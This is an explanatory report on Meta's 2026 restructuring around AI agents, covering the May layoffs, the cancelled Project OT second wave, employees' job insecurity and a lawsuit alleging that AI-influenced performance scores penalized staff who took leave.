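# Meta's 2026 AI restructuring, its layoffs and its employees' job insecurity

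## The August 2026 complaint and its background

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, laid off about 10% of its employees in May 2026 and moved thousands of others to work on artificial intelligence. Its management wanted to run the company with smaller teams and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Many remaining employees feared that they would lose their jobs next. In August, one of them described how that fear had affected her plans for a family.

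The Hindustan Times's *'I gave up on having kids while I'm at Meta'* (2026) reported the employee's statement on the morning of 7 August. She cited fear of a layoff and said family planning seemed "absurd". About eight hours later, International Business Times UK's *Meta Layoff Fears Push Employee to Delay Having Children* (2026) gave the same reason and described her as anonymous.

Both outlets were inconsistent about what she had decided. The Hindustan Times used "gave up" in its headline and "delaying" in its summary, while International Business Times UK used "delay" in its headline and "given up" in the line below. Her own words were "I gave up on having kids while I'm at Meta", which ties the decision to her job. That could mean a postponement if she expects to leave in a year or two, or something close to a final decision if she means to stay for a decade. "Gave up" is the more faithful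 wording as long as it keeps the condition "while I'm at Meta", because "delaying" adds an intention to have children later, which the quoted sentence does not contain.

The statement probably began as an online post rather than an interview, though the evidence is thin. The Hindustan Times ran it in its Trending section, and International Business Times UK tagged its article "meta employee review", which suggests a site where employees rate their employers. One candidate is Blind, an anonymous forum. According to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot, Blind requires users to verify their employment, which it does through a work email address. If she posted there, the check would confirm that she had a Meta address when she registered, but not what she said about her finances, her partner or her other reasons for waiting. For now, her employment at Meta is best treated as unverified.

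International Business Times UK also misreported the size of Meta's latest layoffs, which affects how a reader judges her fear. It said 3,600 jobs were cut, but that was the figure for February 2025. The latest layoffs, in May 2026, cut about 8,000 jobs eleven weeks before the article.

This is one person's account, but other employees had described something similar in the spring. *Meta, LinkedIn Layoffs*, an article published by the Indian broadcaster NDTV around the time of the May cuts, described employees who had put off having children, moving home and taking out loans because they did not know whether they would have a salary in the next quarter. The article covered two companies and gave no count, so neither account shows how common such decisions were at Meta.

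Three days after her statement, the Hindustan Times published *DJ-turned-Meta engineer laid off after 13 years at tech giant* (2026), about a man who had joined Facebook as a contractor in 2012 and later became a full-time engineer. Meta laid him off in May. He said that the decision surprised him, but he remained optimistic about finding another job. He sounded calmer about having been laid off than she did about the prospect. Two people are too few to generalize from, and an engineer with 13 years at a famous company may have better prospects than most. Still, his case suggests why long service gave the remaining staff little comfort.

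The August timing may have added to the speaker's worry. In May, current and former employees had told CNBC that they expected more cuts in 2026, with a possible round in August and another later in the year. The speaker was still afraid in August even though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had told staff that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year," as quoted in NDTV's *She Survived Meta Layoffs. Her Entire Team Didn't*.

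### The company, its pay and its terms

Meta lets people use its social networks for free and charges advertisers to reach them. Advertising brings in nearly 98% of the company's revenue, according to *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by The Straits Times. The layoffs came while the business was doing well, so employees could not take good results as a sign that their jobs were safe. Net income rose to more than 26 billion US dollars in the first three months of 2026.

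Meta trailed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in AI. Zuckerberg, who has near-absolute power over the company, responded in 2025 by investing more than 14 billion dollars in the start-up Scale AI and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new "superintelligence" laboratory. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013, left at the end of that year and later said that Wang had no experience with research. Some longtime employees also doubted Wang's direction, according to the CNBC report, yet Meta was asking its staff to accept upheaval for the sake of that strategy.

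Meta pays its employees partly in salary and partly in company shares. The shares "vest", which means that employees receive them in instalments on set dates. An employee whose job ends before all the promised shares have vested loses some or all of the rest. For example, if a company promises someone 160 shares in 16 equal quarterly instalments, she owns 60 after six quarters. If her job ends then, she could lose some or all of the other 100, which are her unvested equity. She would lose at least as much by resigning as by being laid off.

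This arrangement keeps people in jobs they might otherwise leave. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta and resigned in February 2026, wrote in *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* that he loved his time there, yet counted the days between vesting dates and daydreamed about quitting on the morning after almost every one. Vesting may also help explain why someone would put off having children "while I'm at Meta" instead of looking for a more secure employer, though the August speaker does not mention shares in the words quoted.

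In the spring of 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs and moved another 7,000 people to other jobs inside the company. Reassigned employees kept a salary and a claim to future shares, but could lose the work, team or standing that had made their jobs worth having.

Job insecurity is an employee's own sense that they may lose their job or features of it that they value. Two people with the same chance of being laid off can feel very different levels of it, and a person can feel a great deal of it in a job that turns out to be safe. Whether the fear at Meta was real is therefore a separate question from whether it was well founded, and the fear has effects in either case. Sajid Kazmi, a clinical psychologist whom NDTV interviewed, said that even the fear of sudden job loss is a major traumatic event, which can lead to anxiety, depression and low self-esteem.

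Zuckerberg's reassurance covered only company-wide layoffs, which are cuts that the employer announces across the whole business. An employee who read it closely would have seen that it left room for cuts in a single team or country and for dismissals for poor performance. Meta's staff had recently experienced mass dismissals on performance grounds.

### The layoffs of 2022 to 2025

Meta's first mass layoff followed a period of rapid hiring. Fortune (2022) reported that the company employed just under 72,000 people at the end of 2021, 23% more than a year earlier, and more than 87,000 by the end of September 2022. In November 2022 it cut 11,000 jobs, which left about 76,000 people, still more than at the end of 2021. Employees blamed Zuckerberg for hiring too many people.

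Meta announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023. Fortune (2023) noted them in an article on claims that large technology companies had overhired. The investor Keith Rabois said that Meta and Google had hired thousands of people to do "fake work", out of vanity and to keep them from rivals, and a former Meta employee said that the company had paid her to do nothing. These two accounts do not prove that Meta hired so carelessly. If they were broadly right, though, the cuts of 2022 and 2023 corrected a mistake, and staff could reasonably have expected the cuts to end once Meta had corrected it.

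Meta reportedly cut 4,000 jobs in April 2023. These may be among the 10,000 cuts announced a month earlier, so adding the two figures could count the same people twice. Zuckerberg had named 2023 the "year of efficiency", and some employees told him in internal chats what harm it had done. One wrote, in a message that Reuters obtained and Fortune (2023) repeated, that Zuckerberg had shattered the confidence of many high performers, and asked why they should stay.

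Meta gave a different reason for its February 2025 layoffs, when it cut about 3,600 people, or 5% of its workforce, as low performers. Zuckerberg had told staff in mid-January that cuts were coming. *Mark Zuckerberg warned employees to prepare for an 'intense year'* (Lake, 2025) reports that some of those laid off said they had received glowing reviews. Others objected to the public label, which they would have to carry into a job search. "It feels like we have the scarlet letter on our backs," one told Business Insider, as quoted in HR Grapevine (2025). Employees who lose their jobs have a motive to dispute a judgment of their work, and outsiders cannot check their reviews. But colleagues who kept their jobs could read these public complaints and conclude that a good record might not protect them.

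*Laid-off Meta employees blast Zuckerberg* (Berger, 2025) collected anonymous Blind posts from people who said that Meta had laid them off during or after parental leave. The posts do not establish that leave played any part in the choice of whom to dismiss, but they do show that Meta employees were already discussing a link between having a child and losing a job eighteen months before the August complaint. By contrast, NDTV's article on the May 2026 layoffs describes an employee, whom it called Meera, who kept her job while on maternity leave although the rest of her team lost theirs. She was glad to remain at a company driving the changes in AI, but she also concluded that employees are "very dispensable" and that long hours at the expense of family time are often unwarranted.

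Meta kept hiring between these rounds. It had 87,000 employees in autumn 2022. If it had made all the announced cuts of 11,000, 10,000 and 3,600 and otherwise hired only to replace people who left, it would have had about 62,400 in early 2026. But the 8,000 jobs it cut in May 2026 were 10% of the workforce, which implies about 80,000 employees beforehand. The published figures therefore suggest that Meta added roughly 17,600 people in the meantime, though rounding in the 10% figure alone could shift that estimate by 4,000 in either direction.

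By the same arithmetic, the workforce after the May layoffs was about 72,000, close to its size at the end of 2021, before any layoffs were in prospect. Meta had announced some 32,600 job cuts in under four years, but it had also hired in large numbers. The reason it gave for the cuts changed over time, from too many staff to poor performance to AI. A pregnancy and several months of leave take more than a year, and only one interval between layoff announcements, from March 2023 to early 2025, was much longer than that.

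### Timeline of 2026

- **April:** Meta announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs and close 6,000 vacancies, as reported in Gadget Review's *Meta Workers Rage Against AI-Driven Layoffs on Anonymous Blind Forum*. It also began to record the clicks and keystrokes of employees in the United States to train AI agents.
- **20 May:** Meta carried out the layoffs.
- **June:** Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told employees that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been", according to Weisberger (2026), in *Meta lays off thousands, monitors workers, increases the snack budget*. On 22 June Meta suspended the recording programme.
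- **July:** Fortune (2026) reported on a lawsuit in which 26 anonymous employees, all of whom had taken protected leave, challenged the way Meta chose people for the layoffs.
- **7 August:** The Hindustan Times published the complaint about family planning.
- **31 August:** Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reported that Meta had explored cutting some teams by up to 60% under Project OT, a plan to replace staff with AI, and had cancelled a second wave of layoffs after its AI agents delivered less than management had hoped.
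- **3 September:** Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, drew on a Reuters report about the planned 60% reduction and wrote that Zuckerberg had changed his mind, leaving the company with low morale.

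## The plan to replace much of the work with AI agents

Meta's May layoffs were part of a larger plan called Project OT, short for "Organization Transformation". The plan was for AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with smaller teams of people supervising the agents. Katie Paul of Reuters made the plan public on 26 August 2026 in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. She drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Meta confirmed that Project OT existed but disputed how extensive the planned changes were.

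### From pilots to a company-wide plan

Meta was testing small teams months before its leaders drew up Project OT. In 2025 Alex Schultz, the chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, the head of product, visited Asia and admired start-ups there that were organized around AI. Meta executives also commissioned research into how AI start-ups are structured. According to The Next Web, Gleit told Reuters that practices at Meta's Singapore office had inspired teams in California and New York, and that many of the ideas came from the bottom up. That may well be true of the teams, but a team can adopt a practice because it likes working that way while senior management wants it because it requires fewer people.

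Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, started a pilot that year with five small teams, or pods. Each had two or three engineers and a designer, all using AI tools. According to TechSpot, Meta expected them to build prototypes in four-week sprints instead of the usual six-month planning cycle. A pod could therefore try several ideas and drop the bad ones in the time of one conventional cycle. Archibong compared this to the fast break in basketball, which gives a team more shots and better ones.

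An internal post titled the "AI-Native Playbook" then encouraged other teams to adopt the model. Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* dates the playbook to October, which must mean October 2025 because the article summarizes a report from August 2026. The pods therefore seem to predate the plan for large cuts by about three months.

Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up the plan in January 2026, at their annual retreat at his Hawaii compound. *Zuckerberg 'Admits' Meta's Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026) quotes Reuters's account of a July staff meeting where he described their thinking. Zuckerberg said that his "top people" had worried in January and February that Meta would adapt too slowly, and that executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. He also said that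 agents had since progressed more slowly than he expected. Meta's leaders had therefore based the restructuring at least partly on a forecast of how good agents would become.

Early in 2026 Meta extended the pods to about 1,000 employees working on developer tools in Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses. Meta gave them the titles "AI Builder", "AI Pod Lead" or "AI Org Lead", according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*. By June at least 11 Meta units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted some version of the structure.

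### How the pods work

Under the playbook, pods of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all become "builders", and each could take on tasks outside their original trade, so an engineer might do some of the design. AI agents would do much of the work under the builders' supervision, and "agent-assisted analysis" would help set the day's priorities. One planning document called the remaining staff "talent-dense", meaning that a small team would contain a high share of very capable people.

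The model also had fewer managers. Each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. That works out to roughly six to sixteen pods. Pod leads ran the daily work but had no formal managerial authority. One pod lead complained in an internal post about receiving neither manager training nor access to the tools for rating staff.

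Performance ratings mattered for job security because Meta had already carried out mass dismissals on performance grounds. If pod leads could not rate their colleagues, the unit head presumably had to. Meeting each of 40 people for half an hour a week would take a unit head 20 hours, so a unit head would probably know much less about each person's work than the manager of a team of ten. Meta planned to support unit heads with human-resources staff and "AI systems". It declined to explain that phrase, but said that people, not AI, decided ratings and promotions.

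The human-resources department also created a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including hypothetical "10X Performer" employees. People familiar with the planning told Reuters that Meta intended to spend part of the savings from job cuts on large pay packages for top AI engineers.

### The case for small teams

Small teams need less coordination. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Cutting a team from ten people to four removes 60% of the people and 87% of the pairs, which fall from 45 to 6. The playbook's largest team, with 20 people, has 190 pairs, and its smallest, a pod of three, has 3. The formula overstates the burden, since few members of a large team deal with all the others every week, but large teams do spend more time keeping everyone informed.

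Meta's managers argued that smaller teams would work faster. When the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit in October 2025, Alexandr Wang wrote that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", as quoted in Fortune's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025). In a memo of 18 May 2026, two days before the layoffs, Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, wrote that a "flatter" structure with smaller teams would make Meta more productive and the work more rewarding, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). She also wrote that pods could "move faster and with more ownership", as quoted in *Meta shifts 7000 workers into AI roles* (2026).

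But easier coordination is a reason to have small teams, and Meta could have made its teams smaller without employing fewer people. For example, it could have divided a team of 20 into five pods of four and kept all 20 people. Each pod would have 6 internal pairs, for a total of 30, and the five pods would form another 10 pairs with each other. That makes 40 links to maintain, compared with 190 in a single team of 20.

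To maintain its output with fewer people, Meta also needed each remaining employee to do far more work. If four people replace ten, each must do 2.5 times as much. If five replace ten, each must do twice as much, and if three replace 20, almost seven times as much. Spending less time in meetings could provide some of that increase, but most of it would have to come from agents, and by May Meta's internal data suggested that the agents were falling short.

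In *The Pulse*, Gergely Orosz, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter for software engineers, accepts part of the case. He thinks a very small team can work well if its members are senior, have good judgment and know their product well. He also agrees that engineering teams at start-ups are getting much smaller. He suspects that Zuckerberg feared a start-up would build products faster than Meta, as Facebook once outpaced Myspace. Zuckerberg's remark about executives who feared moving too slowly is consistent with that, though it does not show which competitors they had in mind.

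### Orosz's objections

The start-ups that Meta admired had small teams because they had grown slowly, and they had never carried out mass layoffs. Orosz argues that Meta tried to reach the same team size within a year by removing people from teams that were already running large services. Engineers who leave such a team take much of their knowledge of its software with them. He spoke to teams whose key engineers Meta had moved to labelling data for AI training, and reports that some teams shrank by 30–40% and struggled with their workload. He does not name the teams, so it is hard to tell how typical they were, but TechSpot similarly reports that transfers and layoffs had reduced some engineering units by as much as 30% by the end of May.

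Small teams also have trouble covering emergencies and ordinary absences. Software companies commonly keep an engineer "on call" to respond when a system fails, including at night. Orosz says a healthy rota needs at least six engineers. If six engineers take turns by the week, each is on call for about nine weeks a year. In a pod with three engineers, each is on call for about 17 weeks, and in a pod with two, like some of Archibong's, for 26. Several pods could share a rota, but engineers would then have to repair software that they had not built and might not understand. If one member of a five-person pod is on holiday, another is ill and a third has an appointment, the other two have to do all the work.

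Orosz also expects small teams to have almost no "slack time", the time left after urgent work, which engineers use to try out new ideas, help other teams and recruit. In a pod, they would have fewer colleagues to learn from and would spend much of the day with an AI model whose judgment he doubts. These problems would take time to appear, so a pod could look efficient for several months while its members fell behind in skills they would need later.

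He also considers how the remaining staff would see their own prospects. Someone who has watched AI displace 60% of her colleagues may expect a better model to displace 60% of those who are left. In a team cut from ten people to four, that would leave one or two. She could do excellent work and still have little influence over whether Meta kept her position, because that would depend on the next model.

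### How large the cuts might have been

Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta planned to restructure in two waves, in May and November. It would lay people off, close vacancies, move some employees to new units and push out those it considered poor performers.

A team could therefore lose many more positions than it has layoffs. For example, management might want to cut a team from ten positions, one of them vacant, to four. It could close the vacancy, reassign three employees, dismiss one for poor performance and lay off one. The team would be 60% smaller, but only two of its nine employees would have lost their jobs, one of them through a layoff. If management reassigned nobody, five of the nine would lose their jobs for the same reduction.

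In May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people and moved another 7,000 to teams that work on AI, according to Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). It also closed 6,000 vacancies. Meta had nearly 78,000 employees at the end of March, or about 84,000 positions including those vacancies. If all the reassigned employees left their old positions behind, Meta's existing teams lost 21,000 positions, or 25%, while about 10% of employees lost their jobs. The 25% figure would be lower if Meta moved some teams whole.

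The best evidence of the intended scale across the company is a projection by one human-resources executive, which Paul found in an internal document. The executive expected a cut at least as big as the one of about 25% that Meta had made three years earlier. A quarter of Meta's 78,000 employees is 19,500 people. If the projection covered both waves, at least 11,500 more people would have lost their jobs after the 8,000 in May. Reuters had reported in March that Meta was considering layoffs of 20% or more, roughly in line with the projection.

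The 25% and 60% figures are compatible because they describe different groups. For example, cutting 60% of the jobs in teams that together employed about 42% of Meta's staff would reduce its whole workforce by 25%.

Orosz goes further and suspects that Meta planned to lay off 30–40% of the whole company, which would have been between 23,400 and 31,200 people. The projection had no upper limit, so he could be right, but he cites no document for this. He also says the projected cut was bigger than the earlier one, whereas Reuters wrote "as big as or bigger".

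| Reduction | Where it would apply | Evidence | People, out of 78,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | Some teams, with layoffs as only one of the methods | Two people familiar with the project; Meta confirmed the figure | Unknown, since Meta did not name the teams |
| About 25% or more | The whole company | One executive's projection in an internal document | 19,500 or more |
| 30–40% | The whole company | Orosz's guess | 23,400 to 31,200 |
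| About 10% | The whole company, in May | Meta carried out the layoffs | About 8,000 |

### Meta's reply

Meta described Project OT to Reuters as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas, such as producing training data for its AI models. It confirmed it had planned two waves and that some scenarios reduced individual teams by up to 60%. It would not name those teams, but said the exercise had left out several major units. The scenarios had always included the option to reassign people instead of laying them off, and Meta said it had never intended to cut 60% of its entire workforce.

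Meta said in a written statement that it had asked some teams to work out the possible effects of reassignments, closed vacancies and cuts, and that it had moved thousands of employees to priority work on new teams as a result. The statement, quoted by Arise News, said that Meta had not carried out every scenario and that "it was never assumed we would". Outlook Business' *Meta wanted AI to replace humans* also includes the statement and adds that Meta declined to make Zuckerberg available for comment.

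Much of this is plausible. Planners often examine an extreme case they do not expect to choose, and Meta did reassign nearly as many people as it laid off. Nobody has produced a document that proposed cutting 60% of the company, or about 47,000 people. Meta also said its leaders called off the November wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs.

The word "scenario" describes the 60% figure better than it does the two waves. Meta had set a month for each wave, had carried out the first, and was still planning the second just before the May layoffs. The reply, as reported, also does not address the projection of 25% or more. Management most likely intended to make further cuts in November but had not settled their size, so an employee who suspected this in the spring would probably have been right.

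### The cancelled second wave

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg met senior executives and halted planning for the November wave. Paul's account of the cancellation relies on one internal document. The first wave went ahead the next day, and Zuckerberg then gave the remaining staff his assurance about company-wide layoffs.

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By then many employees were in open revolt, the agents were not delivering the expected gains, and some investors were questioning Meta's spending on AI. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* says the weak results and the backlash together probably explain the decision. That is reasonable, but staff anger and warnings about the reliability of Meta's systems had both been building since March, so neither explains why he acted that night. The layoffs may have forced the timing.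 Zuckerberg was about to address the remaining employees, and he could not honestly tell them to expect no more company-wide cuts that year while his executives were planning some for November.

When employees told CNBC in May that they expected another round of layoffs later in the year, Meta had been planning one. Meta cancelled the November wave eleven weeks before the Hindustan Times published the complaint about family planning on 7 August, but Reuters did not report the cancellation until 19 days after the complaint appeared. Until then, employees without access to the planning documents had only Zuckerberg's word that he did not "expect" more company-wide layoffs, and could not know that he had dropped a specific plan.

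It is unclear whether Zuckerberg dropped the plan for good. Engadget writes that he abandoned "or at least paused" the second wave, and Reuters could not determine what Meta now plans for its workforce. Parts of the company still use the pods. In July, Zuckerberg told staff that he expected agents to bring more benefits within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027. His assurance about layoffs lasts only through the end of 2026.

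## The May 2026 layoffs and the lawsuit over leave

In April, Meta told its staff about the first wave of layoffs. About 8,000 people would lose their jobs on 20 May, according to *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a summary of the later dispute by the law firm Manatt. In the internal memo, Meta said the layoffs were meant to make the company more efficient and offset its other investments, CBS News reports in *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*.

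The second reason gave staff little to act on. Trying to improve a poor review or move off a failing product does not help much if the company is cutting jobs to free money for something else. Roughly 78,000 people knew that about one in ten of them would lose their jobs, and on what day, but not who. Meta was also closing 6,000 vacancies, so anyone who hoped to move to a safer team before 20 May had fewer openings to apply for.

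### Notice, health cover and severance

In mid-July, Fortune reported that all 26 people in the lawsuit over leave still worked for Meta and that separations would begin on 22 July, 63 days after the first notices went out on 20 May. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires large employers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff, so Meta gave three days more than the minimum. New York State requires 90 days, which would have run until 18 August, so staff there may have left later than their colleagues in California.

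Some laid-off employees said they lost access to company systems before receiving any formal written notice, according to *Were You Laid Off by Meta in 2026?*, a web page by the employment law firm Outten & Golden. The firm was using the page to look for clients, so it had an interest in collecting grievances. It did not say how many people had reported this.

The layoffs also put employees' health insurance at risk. Most working-age Americans with private insurance get it through an employer. Federal law generally lets people who lose their jobs stay on the employer's plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the full premium, including the share the employer used to cover. An employee who was pregnant or had a newborn might have to pay that premium just as she lost her salary.

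Meta offered employees severance payments in exchange for giving up their legal claims, according to Outten & Golden, which also described the agreements' non-disparagement clauses as sweeping. In a group layoff, workers aged 40 or older have 45 days under federal law to consider such an agreement and another seven to revoke it after signing. An employee who suspected that Meta had laid her off because she took leave had to choose between a guaranteed payment and a legal claim that might fail. Many people in that position take the money, so the number who sued is a poor measure of how many felt wronged.

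The cuts were global. In the United States, Meta could decide on layoffs first and then give notice. In Britain, an employer that proposes at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must first consult employee representatives about ways to avoid or reduce them. The consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more, and must take place while the employer can still change its mind. An employee who is told that her job is "at risk" may therefore still keep it.

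British law also gives women who are pregnant or on maternity leave, and many parents who have recently returned, priority for a suitable alternative job if their own becomes redundant. The American leave law gives no such priority. But the British right depends on a vacancy, and an employer that closes thousands of open positions has fewer to offer.

### How Meta chose whom to lay off

Twenty-six employees whom Meta had selected for layoff sued the company on 13 July in federal court in Northern California. The complaint names them only as Does 1 to 26. They allege that Meta used AI systems to score and rank staff, and that the scores disadvantaged people who had taken medical or family leave. Meta denies the allegations.

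In the complaint quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), the plaintiffs say that Meta relied on several systems rather than the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work". They list Metamate, an AI assistant that Meta built for its own staff; "second brain" agents, which learn from an employee's messages and documents; and dashboards that track how many tokens an employee uses. Tokens are the units of text that an AI model processes, so the count is a rough measure of how much someone uses AI. The dashboards sorted employees into categories such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled".

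Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that the plaintiffs also point to records of keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content and browser history, and to software that helped managers write performance reviews.

Meta answered with a sworn declaration from Linh Doan, a director in its human-resources department. She stated that business leaders, not AI, had chosen whom to lay off, based on job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. She also stated that Meta had selected none of the 26 because of leave, disability or any other protected characteristic.

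The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a manager rates an employee partly on how much she uses AI, and a business leader later consults that rating when deciding whom to lay off, a person has made the final choice, as Doan says, but a usage dashboard has influenced it. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim Meta's performance reviews took account of AI adoption, and Doan's list includes past ratings. In her declaration, as Sellers describes it, Doan denies that AI made the decisions but does not explain how Meta arrived at the ratings.

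The plaintiffs' weakness is that they know which systems existed but not how the people who chose whom to lay off used them. Judge William Orrick wrote that they "were not in the rooms where it happened". Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) treats this as the main obstacle in such cases, because workers often know little about how their employers use AI.

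Of the alleged inputs, performance ratings are more plausible than keystroke and click data. The ratings cover a much longer period, and Meta acknowledges using them. Meta began recording keystrokes and clicks in April, so by 20 May it had at most seven weeks of that data, which would have been little evidence for judging a career. Its stated purpose for collecting the data was to train AI models. If managers did use it, anyone on leave that spring would have been severely affected, because they would have produced almost no data.

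### How a neutral score can penalize leave

Ranking employees by total output can disadvantage people who take leave, even if nobody intends it. In a hypothetical example, one engineer works all twelve months and completes 10 tasks a month, for a total of 120. Another takes four months of parental leave and completes 12 tasks a month in the remaining eight, for a total of 96. She works 20% faster than her colleague but ranks below him because her total is 20% lower. Dividing each total by the months worked would put her first.

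A measure of AI adoption is harder to adjust for leave. If most of a team learns to use a new agent between January and April, an engineer who returns from leave in May will start where her colleagues were in January. Dividing by months worked does not help, because the dashboard shows which stage she has reached and she has had less time to reach it. According to Sellers, the plaintiffs allege something similar, that Meta kept the systems running for people on approved leave and their productivity and adoption scores then fell.

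One plaintiff, who had a serious health condition, also describes more direct pressure. He says a manager "discouraged and deterred" him from taking leave by warning that Meta would select him for layoff if he did, Fortune reported. If he can prove this, his case does not depend on any software. But it would be evidence about only one manager, unless others gave the same warning.

Press reports and legal summaries differ on what the 26 plaintiffs have in common. Fortune reports that each took protected leave and requested or received an accommodation for a disability. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* says that in the previous 24 months each had either taken or sought leave, or requested or received an accommodation. This broader description is probably closer to the complaint, since it reads like a definition a lawyer would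 draft. The difference matters because someone who requested an accommodation but never took leave would have no gap in output for a scoring system to penalize.

### The legal tests

American law distinguishes punishing someone for taking leave from using a neutral method that happens to hurt a protected group. The plaintiffs allege both in 21 claims under federal and state laws.

The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons such as a birth or a serious illness, and protects their jobs while they are away. An employer may not retaliate against them for taking leave or treat it as a "negative factor" in employment decisions, which Carlton Fields notes include choosing whom to lay off. The manager's alleged warning closely matches what this rule prohibits. If Meta selected the plaintiff because he took leave, it broke the law, regardless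 of how other people on leave fared.

The law is less clear on whether a low score counts as a negative factor when the leave caused it but nobody considered the leave itself. In *Bachelder v. America West Airlines* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled for an employee fired for poor attendance. Some of her absences were protected leave, and the court held that the airline could not count them, whatever its motive. The Meta plaintiffs could argue that low output during leave is the same absence measured another way. Meta could reply that the airline counted the days of leave themselves, while Meta's leaders looked at ratings that reflect many things. The plaintiffs' argument seems stronger than Meta's if a rating fell mainly because of the missing months, and much weaker if the employee had poor ratings before her leave.

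Under the Act, an employer may lay off a person on leave if it would have laid them off anyway. If Meta had closed an entire team, for example, the Act would not have protected the job of a member who was on parental leave.

A disparate impact claim challenges an employment practice for its unequal effect, whether or not the employer meant to discriminate. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, employees first identify a practice and show that it harms a group the law protects, such as women, more than others. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The employees can still win if they show that another method would have served the business as well with less harm, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

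Title VII does not list leave-taking as a protected characteristic, so the plaintiffs have to connect leave to one that it does list. Women can point to pregnancy. If a scoring system penalizes long absences, and mothers take longer absences than fathers, the system may disadvantage women more than men. A father whom Meta laid off after paternity leave would find that argument harder to use and would probably have a stronger claim under the leave act. An employee with a long illness could sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which also covers neutral standards that screen out disabled people.

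In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Employees can still bring these cases but can expect less federal help. California's new rules, by contrast, forbid employers to use automated decision systems that have a discriminatory effect based on sex or disability, according to Carlton Fields.

According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, the plaintiffs also accuse Meta of failing to test its systems for bias, which they say California and New York City require. The New York City claim looks doubtful because the city's law covers tools that screen people for hiring or promotion and does not mention layoffs.

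The California rules on automated systems apply only if Meta used such a system, but the leave act would apply even if managers chose whom to lay off without one. The plaintiffs could therefore fail to prove that AI was involved and still win their leave claims.

### What unequal layoff rates would show

The plaintiffs allege that Meta disproportionately laid off people who had taken leave, but having 26 plaintiffs does not establish that. If, hypothetically, 10% of Meta's 78,000 employees had taken protected leave in the previous two years, that would be 7,800 people, and layoffs chosen at random would still have included about 780 of them. Finding 26 who were willing to sue is therefore consistent with either discrimination or chance. Testing the allegation requires comparing the layoff rate among people who had taken leave with the rate among everyone else.

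Suppose a hypothetical company has 10,000 employees, 500 of them on leave. It lays off 1,000 people (10% of its staff), including 100 of those on leave (20%). The rate among the other 9,500 is about 9.5%, so people on leave are about twice as likely to lose their jobs. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap. If leave made no difference, the company would lay off about 50 of the 500, and random variation would rarely change that number by more than 13 in either direction.

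In a small group, a higher layoff rate could be due to chance. If only 20 people were on leave, a 20% layoff rate would mean four layoffs where two were expected, and chance alone would produce four or more about 13% of the time. A single team at Meta would usually be too small to test this way.

Even in the larger group, ruling out luck does not prove that the company penalized leave. The invented company might have cut one department much harder than the rest, and that department might have had more people on leave:

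| Invented department | Staff | Laid off | On leave | On leave and laid off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| All others | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Whole company | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

Within each department, people on leave were laid off at exactly the same rate as their colleagues. Their overall rate is 20% only because so many of them worked in recruiting. Employees could still challenge the decision to cut recruiting, but a company that plans to hire fewer people has an obvious business reason for it.

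A fair comparison would therefore look at people in the same job function, level and location, all of which are on Doan's list of criteria. Performance ratings need more care. If managers gave low ratings to people on leave because they had less to show, and the company then laid off 30% of everyone with a low rating, comparing only employees with the same rating would show identical layoff rates for those who took leave and those who did not. That comparison would miss the harm done earlier, when managers gave the ratings. An auditor would first have to check whether ratings fell after leave, and by how much.

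Laid-off employees cannot make these comparisons themselves, because employers do not have to disclose who had taken leave. Federal law does require disclosure about age. When a company asks a group of laid-off workers aged 40 or over to sign away age-discrimination claims, it must disclose the job titles and ages of the people it selected and of those it kept, which gives older workers at least a rough basis for comparison.

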